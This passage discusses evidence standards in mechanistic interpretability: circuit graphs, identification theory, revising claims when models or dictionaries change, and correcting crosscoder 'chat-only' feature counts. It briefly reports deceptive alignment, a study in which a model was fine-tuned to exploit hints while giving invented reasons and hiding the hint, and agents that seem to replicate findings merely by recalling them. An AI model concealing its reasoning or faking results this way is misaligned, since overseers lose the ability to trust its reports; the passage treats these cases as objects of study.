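Researchers disagree about how much evidence interpretability should aim for. The most ambitious view is that explanations should be deep enough to trust on inputs nobody has tested. For Ameisen and colleagues, this "North Star" of circuit research means interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that hold for every input. They acknowledge that their own graphs fall short, because each is valid only for a particular prompt.

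The best argument for this standard is that behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. Barez and colleagues point out that such tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. If we understood the mechanism well enough, we could predict what the model would do in situations no test had covered.

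The direct weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt, and in the addition study they made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

The practical difficulty is that most features are connected to each other, and many of the connections seem to do nothing. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found very large positive weights between features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They tried to filter out such connections by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

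$$V_{ij} \times \frac{\text{average of } a_i a_j}{\text{average of } a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the earlier and later features. Suppose all activations are 0 or 1, and two earlier features each connect to a later one with a weight of 2. If the first is active on 80% of the tokens where the later feature is active, and the second on none of them, their adjusted weights are 1.6 and 0.

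The filtered connections were much easier to interpret. But a connection with an adjusted weight of 0 could still matter on an unusual prompt that activates both features, so the results again depend on which inputs were tested, which this standard is supposed to prevent. The filter also discards an important inhibitory connection when one feature always prevents another from activating, because the two are never active together.

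Joshi and colleagues argue instead that a claim should name a causal quantity that the evidence can identify. Researchers could then work out in advance which conclusions their data can't support. Suppose the positive texts in a dataset are all about holidays and the negative ones are all about illness. A method that learns from differences between texts can't separate sentiment from topic, however large the dataset is. According to identification theory, the remedy is to collect texts in which sentiment and topic vary separately, rather than to train a bigger model on the same texts.

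An identification result applies only when its assumptions hold. A proof may show that a method recovers the right concepts if they vary enough in the data, but someone still has to check whether they do. That may be very difficult when nobody knows which concepts the network uses. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether the assumptions hold in deployment is an open practical question.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours judging methods by success on a measurable task. A task gives a clear result, allows a fair comparison with simpler methods, and guards against features that have excellent reconstruction scores and plausible labels but are useless. Joshi and colleagues object that such success may not carry over, as when a model edit changes the answer to one question but not to a paraphrase of it. A pragmatist can reply that the task should have included paraphrases.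 This reply works well for failures that people can anticipate and measure.

These standards conflict less when the claim is narrow. If a team says only that a probe caught more harmful requests than a simpler classifier, success on new requests is enough. If the team says that a feature causes refusal, it also needs an identified causal effect. The hard case is a claim that a model will not behave dangerously in situations nobody has tested. Task success doesn't cover those situations, identification theory covers them only if its assumptions still hold there, and no one has a complete enough explanation of a large model. For now, developers shouldn't make that claim based on interpretability alone.

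## Revise the claim when the model or the method changes

Developers often retrain a model after researchers have studied it, and interpretability methods also change quickly. Suppose a team reported that an SAE feature contributes to refusal in version 1 of a chatbot. If the developer releases version 2, the claim is still true of version 1 but is only a hypothesis about version 2. If someone finds a flaw in the SAE, the claim about version 1 may have been wrong from the start.

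The two changes often happen together, because researchers usually train a new dictionary for a new model. If the team trains a new kind of SAE on version 2 and can't find the refusal feature, either the fine-tuning or the new SAE could be responsible. They can check by training the new kind of SAE on version 1 too, preferably with several random seeds, since many features differ between seeds. If the feature is usually missing there too, its absence from version 2 isn't evidence that the model changed.

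### What can carry over to another model

Researchers can't say whether a mechanism has survived in a new model until they decide what would count as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a finding could carry over. For heads that attend to the previous token, they are:

| Dimension | What the two models would have in common |
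|---|---|
| Functional | Both have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | The heads work with the same other parts, such as induction heads |
| Configurational | The heads' weights have a similar geometric arrangement |

Trott considers only the functional dimension strictly necessary for two circuits to be the same, though agreement on the other dimensions makes it more plausible that they are. A head's number is a poor guide to its function across two separately trained models, because nothing in training makes head 3 of a layer do the same job in both. A fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so claims about a head's position are more likely to still hold.

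Trott tested two of the dimensions on previous-token heads, using nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size, though they appeared slightly earlier in larger models and attended more strongly to the previous token. Their position was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

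This was close to the easiest possible test, because the heads are simple and the models had the same training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't show that the heads affected the models' predictions in the same way.

### A mechanism can persist while its parts change

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head in a later layer replaced the main "successor head", which promotes the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"). The model's performance on the tasks remained stable, so checking only its answers would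 not have revealed these changes.

The algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) seemed to survive these changes. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues looked for heads that behaved in the expected way, wherever they were in the model. To measure how much each step of the circuit depended on these heads, they divided the effect of ablating them by the effect of ablating everything that could have contributed to the step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output, and they did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed. This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, although a score of 50% leaves room for other routes to appear or disappear.

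The algorithm was also similar in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but some details differed. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, which the larger ones used. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared, helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small they lowered the right name's score. A researcher who applied the GPT-2 account to Pythia unchanged would have got the direction of this effect wrong.

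Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one simple task and in one model family, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms. They studied continued training on the same kind of data. Fine-tuning gives a model new data and often a new objective, so it could change mechanisms in ways they did not test.

### Using an old dictionary on a fine-tuned model

Developers usually make a chatbot by training a base model to predict text and then fine-tuning it for conversation. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding by Kissane and colleagues (2024) that SAEs trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned version. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of the directions in place, so researchers can often use the base model's SAE for a first look at the fine-tuned model.

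However, a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the old labels still hold. Suppose a feature is active only on requests for weapon instructions, and researchers label it "harmful request". After fine-tuning, the model also uses the same direction for questions about medicine doses. The SAE can still reconstruct the activations with low error, because the direction is in its dictionary, but the label is now wrong. Reconstruction error measures how closely the features add up to the right vector, not which texts activate them.

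Something like this may have happened in Gemma 2 2B. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions and found 109 pairs of features, one attributed to each version, that pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. That percentage is uncertain because the dictionary that produced the pairs had flaws, described in the crosscoder case below. Still, the finding is a good reason to read new examples before keeping an old label.

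A high reconstruction error is also hard to interpret. In *Believe it or Not* (ICML 2026), Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model, treating any failure to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations as a sign of new computation.

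The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, so researchers know where to look. But the transcoders couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in answer format. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from fine-tuning.

This also weakens another of the study's conclusions. The pattern of errors was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971, and Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever they contain. But if most of the error comes from format, we would expect a high correlation however the model handles hints. Two features were active on every test prompt but never in the original model. They may be part of the hiding mechanism or may reflect the new format, and only an intervention could distinguish these possibilities.

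### Which tests to repeat first

It makes sense to begin with cheap tests whose results affect how the later ones should be read.

1. **Reconstruction error on the same inputs.** The researcher runs the old dictionary on both models with identical text, so that any difference comes from the models. If the error has risen sharply at the layers and tokens the claim depends on, the old features no longer describe the activations well enough to support it. The text should include the formatting of a conversation. In a better dictionary that Minder and colleagues trained later, 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.
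2. **The predicted effects of interventions.** If the error is still low, the researcher checks the labels on new examples and repeats the original intervention at the same strength, with the same prediction. If the effect has disappeared, another part may have taken over, as in the Pythia models. The researcher should look for a part with the same function elsewhere before concluding that the mechanism has gone.
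3. **A search for new paths.** Both earlier tests examine only the parts named in the old claim. To find others, the researcher has to build new attribution graphs or search for circuits again, including on the kinds of input used in fine-tuning.

The third test is necessary even when the second gives the predicted result. Suppose the old path added 2 to the refusal logit, out of a total of 4. After fine-tuning, it still adds 2, but a new path adds 4, bringing the total to 8. Ablating the old path lowers the logit by 2 in both models, so the claim that this path contributes to refusal still holds, but the claim that it accounts for half of the effect is now false because its share has fallen to a quarter.

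The first test is often impossible on a model of a different size, because an SAE trained on vectors of one length can't process vectors of another. The researcher needs a new dictionary and should start by looking for parts with the same function.

### When the method changes

A better method may show that the old claim was false, or it may only describe the same thing differently. A researcher can tell which by comparing what the old and new accounts predict for the same experiment. If the predictions differ, at least one account is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues corrected an error when they relabelled Claude's addition features, because the old and new labels implied that different sums would activate a feature. But if a larger dictionary divides a "capital cities" feature into one for Europe and one for Asia, both descriptions can be right.

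A revision can affect each part of a claim differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of neuron features lets researchers redescribe some transcoder features as neurons, but it also gives reasons to doubt many of the features that match no neuron. The weight-sparse replication mostly supported the finding about circuit size but cast doubt on the circuits themselves.

A change in the labelling method can look like a change in the features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that automated scores for feature labels vary with choices such as which example texts the labelling model sees. It recommends rescoring the same features several times while varying only one such choice, then calculating the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

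$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance between repeats}}$$

If the variance is 4 between features and 6 between repeats, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.4. The paper treats anything below 0.5 as poor reliability. A drop in a feature's score after a change of labelling model would then be weak evidence that its old label was wrong.

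### How many "chat-only" features survived

The crosscoder is a clear case of a corrected error. It is a sparse dictionary that researchers can train on two models at once. Each feature has one activation $f_j$ but a separate direction for each model, so that, leaving out constant terms,

$$\hat h_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat h_{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

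A feature whose direction has almost no length in the base model contributes almost nothing there, which may suggest that the concept exists only in the chat model.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with most shared by both models and between four and five thousand specific to each. They described the work as preliminary and said that they could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific features.

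Minder and colleagues traced a problem to the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, which is proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model in two ways.

Shrinkage can make a concept that both models share look unique to one of them. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. Leaving the concept out of the base model's reconstruction adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared error, while including it in full adds 0.1 to the penalty. Training therefore reduces its direction in the base model to zero. In the chat model, leaving it out would add 1 to the squared error, more than the 0.5 penalty for including it in full, so the direction survives. The concept now looks unique to the chat model, although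 the base model's activations also contain it and the reconstruction error now includes it.

The other problem, which Minder and colleagues call decoupling, is that the crosscoder can learn a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature for a concept that both models share. If the concept has length 1 in each model, one shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the length penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.

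To detect these errors, the researchers took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the multiplier $\beta$ that made it fit each model's activations best. They then calculated

$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}$$

In a simple case, $\beta$ is the size of the concept multiplied by how often it is present when the feature is active. If the concept always has size 2 in the chat model, and has size 1 half the time in the base model, then $\nu$, the base model's $\beta$ divided by the chat model's, is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This ratio should be near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for a fully shared one. Calculating $\nu$ separately for the base model's reconstruction error and for its reconstruction distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling.

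For Gemma 2 2B, the original kind of crosscoder gave 3,176 chat-only features. Minder and colleagues counted 2,132 of them (67.1%) as false because they had a ratio above 0.6. How many survived depends on how strict the test is, and there is no natural cutoff:

| Both ratios below | Original crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 982 (31%) | 2,035 (64%) |
| 0.4 | 201 (6%) | 979 (31%) |
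| 0.2 | 13 (0.4%) | 301 (9%) |

The BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of text. One shared feature uses less of this limit than two separate ones, which discourages decoupling, and no penalty shrinks weak directions to zero. For a fair comparison, the table uses the 3,176 features that looked most chat-specific in each crosscoder. Under the original rule, based only on the lengths of the directions, just 134 BatchTopK features counted as chat-only, and only one of them was falsely classified.

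An intervention supported the same conclusion. The researchers added chat-specific features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer its predictions came to the real chat model's. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK features and looked at nine tokens near the start of each response, where the models differed most. The half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific closed no more of the gap than the rest, and sometimes less.

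When the researchers added every feature, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on those nine tokens and 59% over full responses. The original crosscoder captured the difference between the models about as well as the new one, so an overall score would not have revealed that it attributed many features to the wrong model.

The problem recurred in four other pairs of models, where 49.5% to 98.3% of the features that the original method identified as unique to the fine-tuned model were false. With BatchTopK, the share was 0% to 13.4% across all five pairs. The 0% figures come from a medical model and a reasoning model for which BatchTopK identified no such features, so none could be false.

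Even with the corrected method, the crosscoder's reconstruction errors over full responses contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its features did. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a chat-specific feature is new or is an existing one that has become active on different text. It is therefore safer to claim that a feature is specific to the chat model than that the model learned the concept during chat training.

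They did not test Claude 3 Sonnet, so we don't know how many of its model-specific features would survive. Lindsey and colleagues found most of those features hard to interpret, which fits the later finding that false chat-only features in Gemma were less interpretable, but this is only indirect evidence. The same doubt applies to their comparison of three models of increasing size, which used the same type of penalty and suggested that the smallest model's middle layers had different features from those of the larger two.

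### Keep a revision record

A revision record states the old claim, what changed, which tests researchers repeated, and what they decided. Four decisions cover most cases:

- **Keep** the claim if the repeated tests gave the predicted results.
- **Narrow** it if it holds only for some versions, inputs or parts.
- **Suspend** it if a change has undermined the evidence but nobody has run the test that would settle the matter.
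- **Withdraw** it if a test contradicted it.

The table applies this to cases from this section. The decisions follow from the published results, but the researchers did not state them in this form.

| Old claim | What changed | Tests repeated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M is a name mover | Training continued past 30 billion tokens | The test of name-moving behaviour | Narrow to the earlier checkpoints |
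| Pythia-160M uses name-mover heads for IOI | The same | Ablations of the whole group of heads | Keep |
| Transcoders for Gemma 3 1B describe its activations | Fine-tuning to exploit hints | Reconstruction error | Suspend for layers 20–23 of the new model |
| 3,176 features are unique to Gemma 2 2B's chat version | Researchers found a flaw in the sparsity penalty | The ratio test and an intervention | Withdraw, and replace with the number that pass a stated cutoff |
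| Thousands of features are unique to the fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet | The same | None on Claude | Suspend |

Suspending a claim means that the evidence no longer supports it, not that the claim is false. It also gives researchers a specific test to run. The record should keep the original wording, because other papers may have relied on it.

### Continuous public review

Individual researchers can keep such records, but readers also need to find other people's corrections. Lan and colleagues propose "continuous reviewing", in which researchers keep refining a piece of work after publication, alongside ordinary peer review. A shared platform would collect what they call meta-results, such as failed replications, partial results and critiques, which bear on a paper but never become papers themselves. Experts would turn good practices from the platform into guidelines, and another system would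 track which arguments each claim depends on.

If dependencies had been tracked in the crosscoder case, a correction to the sparsity penalty could have flagged every result that relied on it, including the comparison of models of different sizes. At present, the information is scattered, and Joshi and colleagues had to search citations, reports of software problems, forum posts and authors' retrospectives to find out which findings in their sample had replicated.

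The proposal would face practical difficulties. Repeating experiments takes time and money, and a replication posted on a platform may earn its author less credit than a new paper. Minder and colleagues estimate that their experiments on a model the size of Gemma 2 2B took about 180 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude 3 Sonnet without access to its activations, so some claims could stay suspended indefinitely.

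Reviewers would also need to agree on what counts as a failed test. Barez and colleagues point out that different interpretability methods use incompatible metrics. If a circuit scores 87% under one ablation and 40% under another, a platform can display both numbers, but someone still has to decide whether the claim should change. An open platform could also attract more comments than its experts have time to check.

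Automation could reduce the work of rechecking claims. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that reads a study's write-up and reruns its experiments. In a trial on 30 pieces of interpretability research, it found failures that reading alone missed. Researchers could use the same approach to rerun an old analysis on a new model version soon after its release.

But language models may appear to replicate published findings when they are only remembering them or making informed guesses, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They also warn that the human explanations used as the standard can be subjective or incomplete. An agent asked to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small may well have read about its name-mover heads. A fairer test would use a newly trained model in which the relevant heads are somewhere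 else, and would require the agent to predict the effects of interventions before running them.
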